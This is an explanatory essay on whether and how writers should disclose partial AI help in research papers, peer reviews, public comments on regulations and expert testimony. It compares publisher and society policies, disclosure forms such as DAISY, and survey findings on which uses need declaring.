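# Disclosure of Undetectable AI Co-Writing in Scholarship and Policy Input

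## What partial AI authorship is and where it matters

Partial AI authorship means that a person and a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that produces text in reply to instructions) both contributed wording or ideas to a text. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which issues recommendations on authorship and peer review, calls the use of language models "ubiquitous". Scholars use them to write papers and peer reviews, members of the public use them to write comments on proposed regulations, and expert witnesses use them for reports to courts. Readers often cannot tell which parts of a text came from a model, or whether any did.

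Xexéo (2026) observed in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that publishers agree that an AI system cannot be an author, that people remain responsible for what they publish, and that writers should disclose relevant AI use. Publishers agree much less on which uses are relevant, partly because "AI help" covers very different things.

### One paragraph, five levels of help

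Suppose a US agency proposes that hospitals report any failure of a diagnostic AI system within 72 hours. The manager of a small hospital sends the agency this paragraph:

> Seventy-two hours is too short for a small hospital. Our one engineer covers three sites. When our imaging software misread a batch of scans last spring, he needed nine days to find the cause, and a report filed on day three would have blamed the wrong component. The agency should ask for a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account within thirty days.

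An author may have written all of a text without AI help. She may have written it and had a tool proofread it, correcting the spelling of "component" and adding a comma. Or she may have written a clumsy draft and had a model polish it, rewording her sentences for grammar, flow and clarity while the content was meant to stay the same.

Expansion is a bigger step, in which the manager types notes ("72h too short, 1 engineer 3 sites, 9 days last spring, maybe two-stage deadline?") and the model turns them into a paragraph. The model adds a clause about day three and a wrong component, which her notes don't mention. The clause fits her argument, and she may not notice that she doesn't know whether it is true. With full generation, she only tells the model to write a comment from a small hospital opposing the 72-hour deadline. The model then supplies the engineer, the three sites and the nine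 days, and perhaps none of them exists.

The agency could receive the same paragraph, word for word, in all five cases.

Researchers have built such levels to study them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They had models polish the reviews, expand their key points into new reviews, or generate reviews from the paper and the reviewing instructions without any human opinion. The key points averaged 163 words and the expanded reviews 679, so the model, which also had the paper to draw on, added about 500 words.

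Models asked only to polish a review's grammar and clarity sometimes added new content. Saha and colleagues traced this to prompts that attached the paper under review, left out an explicit instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. A reviewer who wants only polishing can therefore end up submitting points she never made. Much everyday use also falls within these middle levels. The same paper cites ChatGPT usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing-related interactions involved modifying text the user had supplied.

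Existing classifications divide the range of AI involvement differently. *Project Rachel* (2025) separates AI-assisted writing, in which people keep intellectual ownership throughout, from AI-generated text, which algorithms produce with minimal human intervention. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four levels, one of them for texts in which a model reorganises a person's draft but keeps its facts. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), drawn up by publishers' representatives, sorts AI use into nine classes, most of which concern images, data, code, translation and references. The two that bear directly on prose are refining language and drafting. Drafting includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", so heavy polishing can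 count as drafting.

| Level of help | What the manager supplies | What the model or tool supplies | Closest STM Association class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Proofreading | A finished text | Corrections | Refinement |
| Polishing | Facts, argument and a full draft | New phrasing throughout | Refinement, or drafting if the rewriting is significant |
| Expansion of notes | Some facts and a conclusion | Sentences, links between points, possibly new claims | Drafting |
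| Full generation | An instruction | Facts, argument and sentences | Drafting |

### Wording, reasoning and factual claims

A model may supply a text's wording, reasoning or factual claims. In the hospital paragraph, the reasoning is the step from a nine-day investigation to a two-stage deadline. The factual claims are those about the engineer, the three sites and the nine days, which someone could check.

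More help of one kind usually, but not always, brings more of the others. If the manager drafts her comment in Spanish and a model translates it, the model chooses all the English wording, though the ideas are still hers. The reverse also happens, as when she asks a chatbot what is wrong with the 72-hour deadline, picks up the idea of two-stage reporting and writes every sentence herself. Xexéo allows for this case, in which AI gives conceptual support but none of its sentences appear in the text. It does not fit well into any of the five levels, and inspecting the wording could not reveal it.

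The distinction has a basis in older research on writing. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) draws on a 1981 theory by Flower and Hayes, in which writers move back and forth between planning what to express, putting the plan into words and reviewing the result. Writers seem to care which of these steps AI takes over. In work the paper reviews, people writing texts valued mainly for their content tended to resist AI help with planning and were more open to help with putting ideas into words.

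Still, the boundary is blurry. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) lists refining a draft's "logic and flow" among the ways AI makes writing clearer, but changing the logic changes the reasoning. Even a one-word edit that smooths a sentence can strengthen a factual claim, as when a model replaces "might have blamed the wrong component" with "would have blamed the wrong component".

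Readers may want to know who thought of the content, who checked it and who is accountable for it. These questions fairly closely match the authorship criteria in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must contribute substantially to the work's conception, design or data, draft the work or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality.

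The answers can vary independently. The manager could generate her whole comment, then confirm every fact with the engineer and sign it, or she could write every word unaided and check nothing. Xexéo objects that the statement "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" is "often true but weak" because it omits these details, and proposes that writers separately describe the form of the AI's intervention, how the text came about and how a person evaluated it.

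### What four kinds of text ask of their authors

A research paper is expected to report original findings. Its authors submit a manuscript to a journal or conference, where an editor may reject it without full review (a desk rejection) or send it to outside experts, whose reports inform the decision. According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, editors should base their decisions on a manuscript's relevance, originality, quality and contribution to the evidence. Elegant prose is a small part of these criteria, which helps explain why many journals tolerate polishing.

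Editors rely on peer reviewers for independent judgment. They choose each reviewer for what that person in particular would notice, and they could get a model's opinion directly if they wanted one. ICMJE already expects reviewers to tell the editor the name of any trainee or colleague who helped them. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* adds that reviewers must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose any use. Reviewers must also keep manuscripts confidential, which may rule out uploading them to an AI service.

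Under the US procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, usually takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Anyone may comment. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that the process is not like a ballot, because an agency may not base its rule on how many comments favour or oppose it. But the agency must consider and answer the significant comments. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, quotes the governing statute as inviting "data, views, or arguments" from "interested persons".

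Authorship matters differently for arguments, data and views. An agency can weigh an argument, such as the one for a two-stage deadline, on its merits, whoever thought of it. The nine days count as evidence only if they happened, and the agency has little besides the manager's word for that. A view is worth hearing as a view only if a real person holds it.

Expert testimony has the strictest requirements. In US federal courts, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* admits a qualified expert's opinion only if the side offering it shows that, more likely than not, it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Much of this evidence is written. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a written declaration can carry the force of a sworn one if the signer dates it and affirms under penalty of perjury that it is true. *Perjury Cases*,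 archived guidance from the US Department of Justice, confirms that prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury. Of the three things a reader may want to know, criminal law therefore governs who answers for the text. Who did the thinking also matters, because the court is relying on the expert's own qualifications.

### Why a disclosure rule depends on honesty

Many institutions respond to AI co-writing by asking writers to declare whether and how AI helped. Two features of AI co-writing make these disclosure statements hard to verify.

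The AI's contribution to a co-written text is partial, so a reliable sign that a model was involved fits permitted polishing and forbidden generation equally well. The same sign would be enough to identify generated text if models wrote either all of a text or none of it. The contribution is also often undetectable, meaning that nobody can identify it from the text alone with an error rate low enough to justify acting against an individual. Detectors, programs that estimate from a text whether a model wrote it, can catch much fully generated writing but still mistake some polished human work for it. Zhao and colleagues give reason to expect such trouble, because the degree of AI involvement is a fact about how a text was written, and a detector's output does not directly recover it.

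Writers know how they used AI, and readers usually have to take their word for it. Financial conflicts of interest also depend on self-reporting, but a payment leaves records with someone else, and a journalist or rival may find them. AI use leaves traces in chat logs and in the writing record (the saved drafts or version history that show where each passage came from), but the writer usually controls access to these.

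When AI co-writing can't be detected, a paper without a disclosure statement may come from someone who used no AI or from someone who chose not to mention it, and any penalty for disclosure falls on honest writers. A disclosure rule may still do some good, even if nobody can check compliance from the text. Conscientious writers will follow it, and a false declaration gives an institution grounds to act when other evidence surfaces, such as a citation to a work that does not exist. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, conclude from a survey of AI across the research process that its use is becoming more a problem of governance (disclosure, attribution and responsibility) than of detection.

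### Ghostwriting, plagiarism, form letters and impersonation

AI co-writing most closely resembles ghostwriting, since in both cases the named author presents sentences they did not write. But a ghostwriter is a person who can refuse to write something false, remember what the client supplied, and explain it later if questioned. ICMJE already covers hired help of this kind. It says that writing assistance and language editing do not by themselves earn authorship but should appear in the acknowledgments, and it asks authors to report AI writing assistance there too. A model also costs far less than a ghostwriter, so people who would never have hired one can now get equivalent help.

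Plagiarism is taking someone's words or ideas without credit. It has a victim and usually an original to compare with the copy, while most AI-written passages have neither. A model can still reproduce a source without attribution, and the ICMJE holds the human author responsible for ensuring that it has not.

When an advocacy group asks its supporters to send an agency a form letter, the supporters did not write it, but they are real people who chose to send it, and the repetition is easy to see. Agencies use software to group identical comments. A model can word each supporter's letter differently, which may make the campaign look like many people who reached the same opinion separately.

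Impersonation concerns the name on the text. The Administrative Conference of the United States defines falsely attributed comments as those attributed to people who did not submit them, which can happen without AI. It separately defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance was generated by software "rather than by humans". The hospital manager's fully generated comment, sent under her own name, would be computer-generated but correctly attributed. Her polished comment would be neither computer-generated nor falsely attributed. The version developed from her notes does not clearly fit these definitions, which the Conference adopted in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

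### Four views of what writers owe their readers

Some people think writers should declare every use of AI in a text, however small. Others would require a declaration only when AI affected the substance, so the manager could use it to polish her comment without saying so. A third group thinks people should write certain texts themselves, especially peer reviews, even if they would disclose their use of AI. A fourth holds that writers who take responsibility for the content don't have to explain how the sentences were produced.

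Part of the dispute is about facts. These include whether anyone can detect AI help in a single text, whether writers disclose it when asked, how readers treat those who do, and how much damage undisclosed use has done so far to peer review, public comment and testimony. Detection matters because a ban or a duty to declare is less useful if breaches can't be detected. No amount of evidence would settle the rest of the dispute, which is about whether the manager still owes the agency an account of who did the thinking once she has checked the nine days and put her name to them.

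## The view that every use of AI in a text should be declared

People who want writers to declare every use of AI don't usually object to the use itself. They would let the hospital manager polish, expand or even generate her comment with AI, as long as she told the agency. The view has had the most influence in scholarly publishing. The European Association of Science Editors, in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), asks authors to declare "all information regarding AI use" for a manuscript. It also wants journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to report regularly on breaches.

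### The case for declaring everything

The argument has four premises: readers judge a text by how its author made it, only the author knows how she did so, declaring it is little trouble for her, and an author who doesn't declare help misrepresents who did the work.

Methods sections exist because readers care how authors reached their results, and journals publish financial interests for much the same reason. *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure*, from the Southern African Regional Universities Association (SARUA), extends this reasoning to ideas. Readers assume that a position in a journal article comes from its author unless she indicates otherwise. She can cite a published work if she found the position there, but if a chatbot suggested it, she has to tell readers some other way.

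Readers can't tell from a text whether its author used AI. An author who says nothing about it may have used none or may be hiding it. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation draft for research articles, adds that she may have used AI in ways she considered minor, or may never have thought about disclosure. If authors had to declare every use, there would be fewer innocent explanations for silence.

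The declaration can be very short. The template in Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) is two sentences long, with blanks for the tool and the reason. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, point out that a declaration may also protect the author, because it can serve as evidence if a detector later wrongly flags her paper for breaking the rules.

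The premise about misstated work comes from the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) summarises their argument that undisclosed AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who did parts of the work. For example, a university that hires someone for her data analysis would want to know if a model did it.

These arguments support declaring many uses. The case for declaring every use also depends on who decides which uses matter. Under a narrower rule the author decides, and she has an interest in deciding that hers don't matter. She may also misremember what the AI did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did creative writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they made substantial errors about whether they or the AI had produced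 particular ideas and sentences, and the mixed tasks caused the most errors. In Ahmetoglu and colleagues' own design sessions, a professor who also edits and reviews said of AI language help that "it would never cross my mind to declare that", and then recalled having used AI to come up with titles.

The best reason to require disclosure of every use is probably that writers can more easily answer honestly whether they used a model than whether it made a real difference. Resnik and Hosseini favor a narrower rule. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, they recommend disclosure when the use is intentional and substantial, such as when AI directly affects the results or generates content, data or images.

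The premise that declaring AI use burdens authors little is the weakest of the four. Filling in the template's two blanks takes a minute, but Elsevier also advises authors to keep a separate record of their AI use, which may include prompts, outputs and tracked changes. Readers may also think less of an author who admits to using AI, and a template can't prevent that. The memory research supports the view but also counts against it, since an author who has forgotten what the model contributed can't declare it under any rule.

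### The rules now in force

Of the large bodies, ICMJE comes closest to this view. In January 2026 it added a new section on AI to its recommendations. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the manuscript. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes AI spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable but doesn't exempt them from disclosure, and asks authors to disclose "if and how" they used AI. It also warns editors that some authors won't admit to using AI when asked.

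The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, issued its statement much earlier, on 13 February 2023 according to Oklahoma State University's *Publisher policies*. The statement requires authors to disclose which tool they used and how.

Under the policy Elsevier updated in June 2026, authors needn't declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but they should declare a tool's substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation. In Elsevier's announcement, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Zhang (2026) explains that readers, reviewers and editors should be able to see where AI "has played a meaningful role", which is a narrower aim than declaring every use. However, the same update made declarations more necessary. In April 2025, according to the Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025),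 Elsevier let authors use AI in writing only to improve readability and language, so an honest declaration could mean little more than polishing. Elsevier now also permits AI help with generating ideas and identifying research gaps, so the same two-sentence statement can cover far more.

Springer Nature has moved towards the stricter view. Its earlier guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing", which it defined as improving human-written text for readability, style, grammar and tone. The publisher introduced a new framework in September 2026, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the publisher's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, authors "should" now declare AI copy editing. But a traffic-light table in the same guidance puts polishing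 with a language model in the green column, where disclosure merely "enhances trust and transparency". An author who used AI only to improve grammar could reasonably read disclosure as either required or optional.

The *Science* journals require more detail than most. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that this includes tool names, versions and in some cases the prompts.

In computing, most rules come from professional societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) permits AI-created content if authors fully disclose it, and tells those who are unsure to "err on the side of caution". Mohapatra and Pruthi describe the rules of IEEE, the engineering society, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as open-ended, meaning that authors should disclose any use. IEEE's wording is less strict than their description. A paper published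 under the name So, an AI persona used by the Project Rachel researchers, quotes IEEE as placing AI editing and grammar enhancement "generally outside the intent" of its policy.

| Body and date | What authors declare | Where | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Whether and how they used AI, including tool and purpose | Cover letter and manuscript | Nothing |
| COPE, February 2023 | Which tool they used and how | Materials and Methods, or a similar section | Nothing named |
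| Elsevier, June 2026 | Tool, purpose and extent of oversight | Separate statement before the references; Methods for use in the research itself | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks; accessibility tools |
| Springer Nature, September 2026 | Use of generative AI, including copy editing | Declaration at the end; Methods for use in the research itself | Unclear for light polishing |
| ACM, since 2023 | Content created with generative AI | In the work, for example in the acknowledgements | Language-only edits |
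| IEEE, since 2023 | Any use, as Mohapatra and Pruthi describe it | Limited guidance, on the same reading | Editing and grammar, generally |
| AAAI, since 2023 | Any use | Limited guidance | Nothing named |

Policies define the penalties for nondisclosure less clearly than the duty to disclose. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". COPE makes authors liable for any breach of publication ethics, including in the parts an AI tool produced. Elsevier and Springer Nature attach no specific penalty to a missing declaration. However, Elsevier may reject a manuscript for fabricated references, and Springer Nature forbids authors to have a model generate core research reasoning without disclosing it. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, computer science conferences don't strictly enforce their disclosure rules.

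### Why an AI system can't be an author

If a model wrote half of a paper, the most direct way to tell readers would be to list the model as an author. Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers, and all of them forbid this.

AI tools are excluded from authorship because an author makes promises that someone may later hold her to. COPE notes that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Elsevier and ICMJE also expect every author to approve the final version and answer for its accuracy. If the data in a paper turn out to be wrong, a journal can write to the author and her university can open an inquiry. Neither can hold a chatbot to account in these ways, however capable it is.

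The bar on listing AI as an author strengthens the case for declarations, because AI can't be credited in the byline. ICMJE also tells authors not to cite AI as an author or reference AI-generated material as a primary source, which leaves the declaration as the place to credit it. Publishers don't all agree about citation. According to the Usher Institute's collection, in April 2025 Sage wanted authors to cite AI-generated content in their references, in the form "ChatGPT. 2023. San Francisco: OpenAI".

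### What 65 conferences require

Mohapatra and Pruthi checked the policies of 65 leading computer science conferences in January 2026 and again in May, and published their findings in August. Thirty-five had rules on AI disclosure. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the policies of AAAI, ACM, IEEE and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Twenty-one of them linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's policy.

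A gap in a society's policy therefore spreads to many conferences. One large gap is that none of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure statement must contain, although ACL and ACM give clear conditions for when authors must disclose. The societies have revised their policies only one to four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, while AI tools have changed greatly.

Authors can follow a rule that covers every use of AI and still tell readers almost nothing about any particular use. ACM offers a sample sentence saying that ChatGPT was used "to generate sections of this Work, including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who pasted this into her acknowledgements would seem to have complied, but her readers still wouldn't know which tables came from the model or whether the data in them were real.

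### Spell-checkers, translators and word processors

Taken literally, the view requires authors to declare a spell-checker that uses AI. Hardly anyone wants this, because readers would learn nothing from it. Defenders can exempt certain types of tool without leaving authors to decide which uses matter. Elsevier does something like this. Its policy covers tools that can generate output for use as content, and excludes spelling and grammar checkers in word-processing software. But this distinction works only if the two kinds of tool stay separate, and a language model can correct a comma and rewrite the whole sentence in response to the same click.

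Translation is a much better case for the view. If the hospital manager wrote "nueve días hábiles" (nine working days) and the model gave "nine days", it would have changed one of her facts, and an agency that knew about the translation could ask for the Spanish. Elsevier requires authors to disclose AI translation and wants someone who knows both languages and the subject to check the result. But Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that this disclosure may reveal to reviewers that the author isn't a native speaker of English and so reinforce existing biases. They suggest hiding such statements until the review is over. Elsevier exempts disability-related tools used only for accessibility, perhaps because declaring them could similarly reveal the disability. These cases are difficult for the view that every use should be declared, because the use can be extensive and there is still a decent reason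 not to disclose it during review.

A rule that every use of AI be declared is hardest to follow when the AI is built into a word processor. In April 2025, Sage classed a word processor's suggestions for the next word or a more concise phrase as "assistive" AI, which authors didn't have to disclose. At the time, Taylor & Francis required authors to acknowledge "any use" of generative AI tools and to state the tool's full name and version number, how they used it and why. Someone who accepts forty suggestions over three months of drafting could easily comply with Sage's rule. To comply with Taylor & Francis's, she would have to notice each time a suggestion came from a generative tool, find out which version, and remember it at submission. Some participants in the DAISY design sessions proposed software that records AI use as it happens and drafts the statement from the log. Others feared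 that this would turn a matter of trust into surveillance.

### If everyone declares

As more editing software includes AI, nearly every paper will need a declaration if authors must declare any use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 816 researchers in which 81% had already used AI for some research activity. If every article says "the authors used AI", readers can't use that sentence to tell a polished paper from a generated one. Weaver and colleagues report a related worry that a separate AI statement could become obsolete once AI use is entirely normal.

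Defenders reply that this is a fault of the one-line statement and that structured forms can fix it. The most developed example is DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research), which Ahmetoglu and colleagues built and tested. An author using it marks the level of AI support as none, low, medium or high for each of six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. She can add a note to each on what the AI did and where. Further fields cover the tools, the data she shared with them, any safeguards, and how people reviewed the output. The program turns her answers into a statement that she can edit.

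The researchers tested the DAISY form with 31 academics, who each chose a paper they had helped to write and produced disclosure statements for it with and without the form. The DAISY statements were on average 127 characters longer and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred the versions they could edit, and the extra detail didn't make them less comfortable with disclosing. The study was small, and a complete statement can still be inaccurate, because an author can fill in every field and still forget or conceal what a model did.

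Weaver and colleagues propose a finer division into 18 research tasks, from idea generation through data cleaning to translation and editing. Their draft would apply these categories only to substantive uses, but a broader rule could use the same list. They are also consulting on whether every paper should carry a statement, even if there is nothing to declare, as many journals already require for conflicts of interest. Readers would then not have to guess whether a missing statement meant that no AI was used. The requirement would also add paperwork for authors, reviewers and publishers, and singling out AI might add to the stigma that discourages people from declaring its use.

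Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template in which authors list the important tasks they used AI for and those they didn't, describe how they checked the output, and accept responsibility. Their own disclosure follows the template in four sentences and is much more useful than a bare statement that they used AI. They used Claude Code, a programming tool, to help run the extraction of disclosure statements in parallel and checked the code by hand. They did not use AI to generate data, theory or hypotheses.

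The same paper contains the best evidence against relying on templates. In submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, Mohapatra and Pruthi found one disclosure statement repeated word for word in 95 papers. They ruled out shared authors, and a detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement included all the details that researchers had told them they expected, but it could hardly have described 95 separate projects accurately. Authors could copy an official template just as easily.

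A stock declaration is harder to paste into a form that requires a separate answer for each task, though an author in a hurry can still tick "low" for every task. When authors answer honestly, structured forms address the complaint that declarations will become meaningless, because a reader can skip "language editing: low" and look for "analytical support: high". However, every author still has to fill in the language-editing row, even though most readers can ignore it.

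## The view that only substantive AI contributions need declaring

Some researchers would drop the language-editing row from the form. They think a writer needs to disclose AI help only when it contributed to a text's substance. The hospital manager could have a model rephrase her comment without telling the agency, but if the model came up with the two-stage deadline, she should say so.

Supporters disagree about how to turn this into a rule. Some would require authors to disclose any use above a threshold. Others argue that authors should be free to choose whether to disclose the most common use, help with writing.

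### Two ways to draw the line

Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication*, would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when the author directly employs AI for a specific purpose, which seems to exclude AI running unnoticed inside a search engine. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on the findings, or when it directly affects the publication's content. They treat editing existing text for grammar, spelling or organisation as insubstantial, so disclosing it is optional.

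The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) bases disclosure on novelty instead. Authors needn't declare help with the language of their own content, but they must declare new text or new ideas. An author can apply this test by checking the model's version for anything that wasn't in her draft, whereas Resnik and Hosseini's test also requires her to judge whether the addition mattered. But a strict novelty test would require her to declare even a bland new sentence introducing the next section, which no reader needs to know about.

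Neither test has settled which AI contributions need declaring. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (October 2026), Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock repeated that authors need to disclose only substantial and deliberate uses, such as writing text, but acknowledged that researchers still disagree about which contributions count.

### The case for leaving it to the author

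*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for exempting help with wording from mandatory disclosure. In 2023, Hosseini and two co-authors had instead wanted researchers to note which passages AI affected and submit their exchanges with the model as an appendix, according to *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026).

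Hosseini and colleagues define writing assistance as revising existing text to improve its grammar, style and readability. They exclude new sentences written by a model, because these may repeat other people's ideas without credit. They then challenge three common reasons for compulsory disclosure.

One argument for declaring all AI use is that authors shouldn't take credit for a machine's work. Hosseini and colleagues reply that some help is too ordinary to credit. They point out that nobody acknowledges a thesaurus or a word processor, even if the paper couldn't have been written without one, and they expect AI editing to become just as ordinary.

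Another argument for declaring AI editing is that readers could treat the edited passages with more caution. To do that, they would need to know which model changed which sentences and at whose request, and hardly any author will keep such a record. In practice, readers get a sentence saying that the authors used ChatGPT to improve readability, which doesn't tell them where to be careful.

The last reason given for disclosure is that it helps editors enforce their policies. But according to Hosseini and colleagues, no journal had banned AI writing assistance, so the only rule disclosure could help editors enforce was the disclosure rule. They took Springer Nature's exemption for AI copy editing as a sign that disclosure mandates would soon collapse, though the publisher has since moved towards asking authors to declare AI copy editing.

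Supporters of a voluntary rule can also compare AI help with help from people. Earp and colleagues note that journals don't require co-authors to record who wrote which paragraph, or to keep minutes of every meeting where they discussed ideas. They use this to argue against demanding full chat logs, and it is a good argument for that purpose. It is a weaker argument against a one-line declaration, because ICMJE already asks authors to acknowledge language editing by people. If many authors ignore that rule, this shows only that they might ignore a rule about AI too.

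The weakest step in the argument for voluntary disclosure is the claim that a model delivers what the user requests. Hosseini and colleagues think authors can therefore separate writing assistance from text creation, since a request for better grammar produces better grammar. But Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish peer reviews sometimes added content. Hosseini and colleagues' own paper includes a counterexample from one of its reviewers. An author asks a model to improve and shorten a sentence reporting no difference between male and female participants, and gets back "no difference was found across genders". The model has replaced sex with gender, which in many studies is a different variable.

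Hosseini and colleagues would still let authors disclose writing help voluntarily, by ticking boxes at submission. The answers would become visible only after publication. The sample categories include grammar checks and style enhancement, but also "Finding Examples to Improve Comprehension". Much of an argument can depend on an example, as it does on the misread scans in the manager's comment, so even this list covers more than wording.

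### Fairness to people writing in a second language

A rule requiring disclosure of every use of AI applies equally to all authors, but those who write fluent English have less to declare. Someone writing in a second language may need a model to write as well as a native speaker does without one. Hosseini and colleagues cite research reporting bias against non-native speakers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi fear that disclosure would reinforce this bias. If it did, the authors who gain most from AI editing would be the most likely to suffer for disclosing it.

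Earp and colleagues mention three other groups who may depend on such help: people with conditions that affect writing, such as dyslexia or repetitive strain injury; people with heavy caring responsibilities; and researchers at institutions that can't provide editorial support. A professor at a rich university, by contrast, can ask a human assistant to tidy a draft.

Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, suggests that authors may fear that a polished manuscript will score lower if they declare AI help, but also that a journal will ask why they reported important data in awkward English when they could have used AI.

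These are good reasons to keep language-help declarations away from reviewers, but they don't show that declarations should be voluntary. A journal could require everyone to declare language help and hide the answers until it had accepted the paper, as Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* instead proposes that authors tell editors about all AI use but tell readers only about uses likely to influence the scientific material, partly because statements about language editing may disadvantage people who rely on it. This seems the wrong way round for a second-language author, since editors decide whether she gets published.

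A voluntary rule has one advantage over delayed disclosure, because the author never has to reveal her language help to anyone. Whether this matters depends on how readers treat published authors who disclose such help.

### What 109 computer scientists thought

Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer science researchers about 21 research tasks. Respondents rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use in each task, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always needed), under three conditions. One didn't specify how much the human contributed. In the high-involvement condition, the author did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. In the low-involvement condition, the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely.

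The mean rating was 2.95, very close to "sometimes needed" on the scale. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that publishers make disclosure mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or above, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest.

| Task given to AI | Mean rating | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | Mandatory |
| Developing theoretical models or frameworks | Between 3.54 and 4.02 | Mandatory |
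| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 | Mandatory |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | Recommended |
| Creating or modifying figures | 3.00 | Recommended |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | Recommended |
| Drafting parts of a paper | About 2.95 | Recommended |
| Editing for readability | Just under 2.5 | Optional |
| Identifying relevant literature | 2.46 | Optional |
| Formatting references; suggesting a structure; proposing a title or keywords | 2.46 or lower | Optional |

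Low human involvement raised the ratings by 0.49 points on average, and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. In data analysis, low involvement raised the median rating by a point, while high involvement lowered it by less than half a point. In idea generation and research design, high involvement had the larger effect, lowering the median by a point. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that respondents feared errors when AI analysed data with little supervision, and were reassured about ideas when people kept control of them.

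The survey broadly supports the threshold view, because most writing tasks ranked near the bottom and most of the top tasks shape a study's findings. Its results fit the proposed tests less well. Resnik and Hosseini would require disclosure of both AI-generated data and AI-generated images, but respondents rated synthetic data a full point above figures. They also rated translation, which is supposed to preserve an author's content, above drafting, which creates some of it. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that translation can introduce subtle errors. Second-language authors also have a particular need for translation, so the fairness argument conflicts with the respondents' ratings.

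Answers varied widely, so a mean near 3 doesn't show that respondents agreed disclosure is sometimes necessary. The respondents were volunteers with an average age under 27, and 56 of them had less than a year's experience of peer review. Their answers may reflect what young authors expect of each other more than what editors need.

Mohapatra and Pruthi's data also bear on the worry that trivial declarations bury important ones. Among the disclosure statements in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 96.5% mentioned AI editing of the paper and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. A reader looking for AI-generated data would have to read nearly fifty statements, on average, to find one that mentioned it. Authors probably use AI for polishing far more often than for making data, so the figures don't show that anyone concealed the more serious use. A structured form such as DAISY would let readers find the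 important declarations without exempting polishing from disclosure.

### Hard cases

Suppose the manager's draft complains about staffing and then mentions the misread scans, and a model puts the scans first. Under Resnik and Hosseini's test she needn't disclose this, since it only reorganises existing text, and the survey respondents would mostly agree. But suppose the model also inserts "therefore" between the nine-day investigation and the two-stage deadline. The draft now presents the investigation as a reason for the deadline, which she hadn't done. The ACL's test would arguably cover this as a new idea, but she could disclose it only if she noticed that the added word had introduced one.

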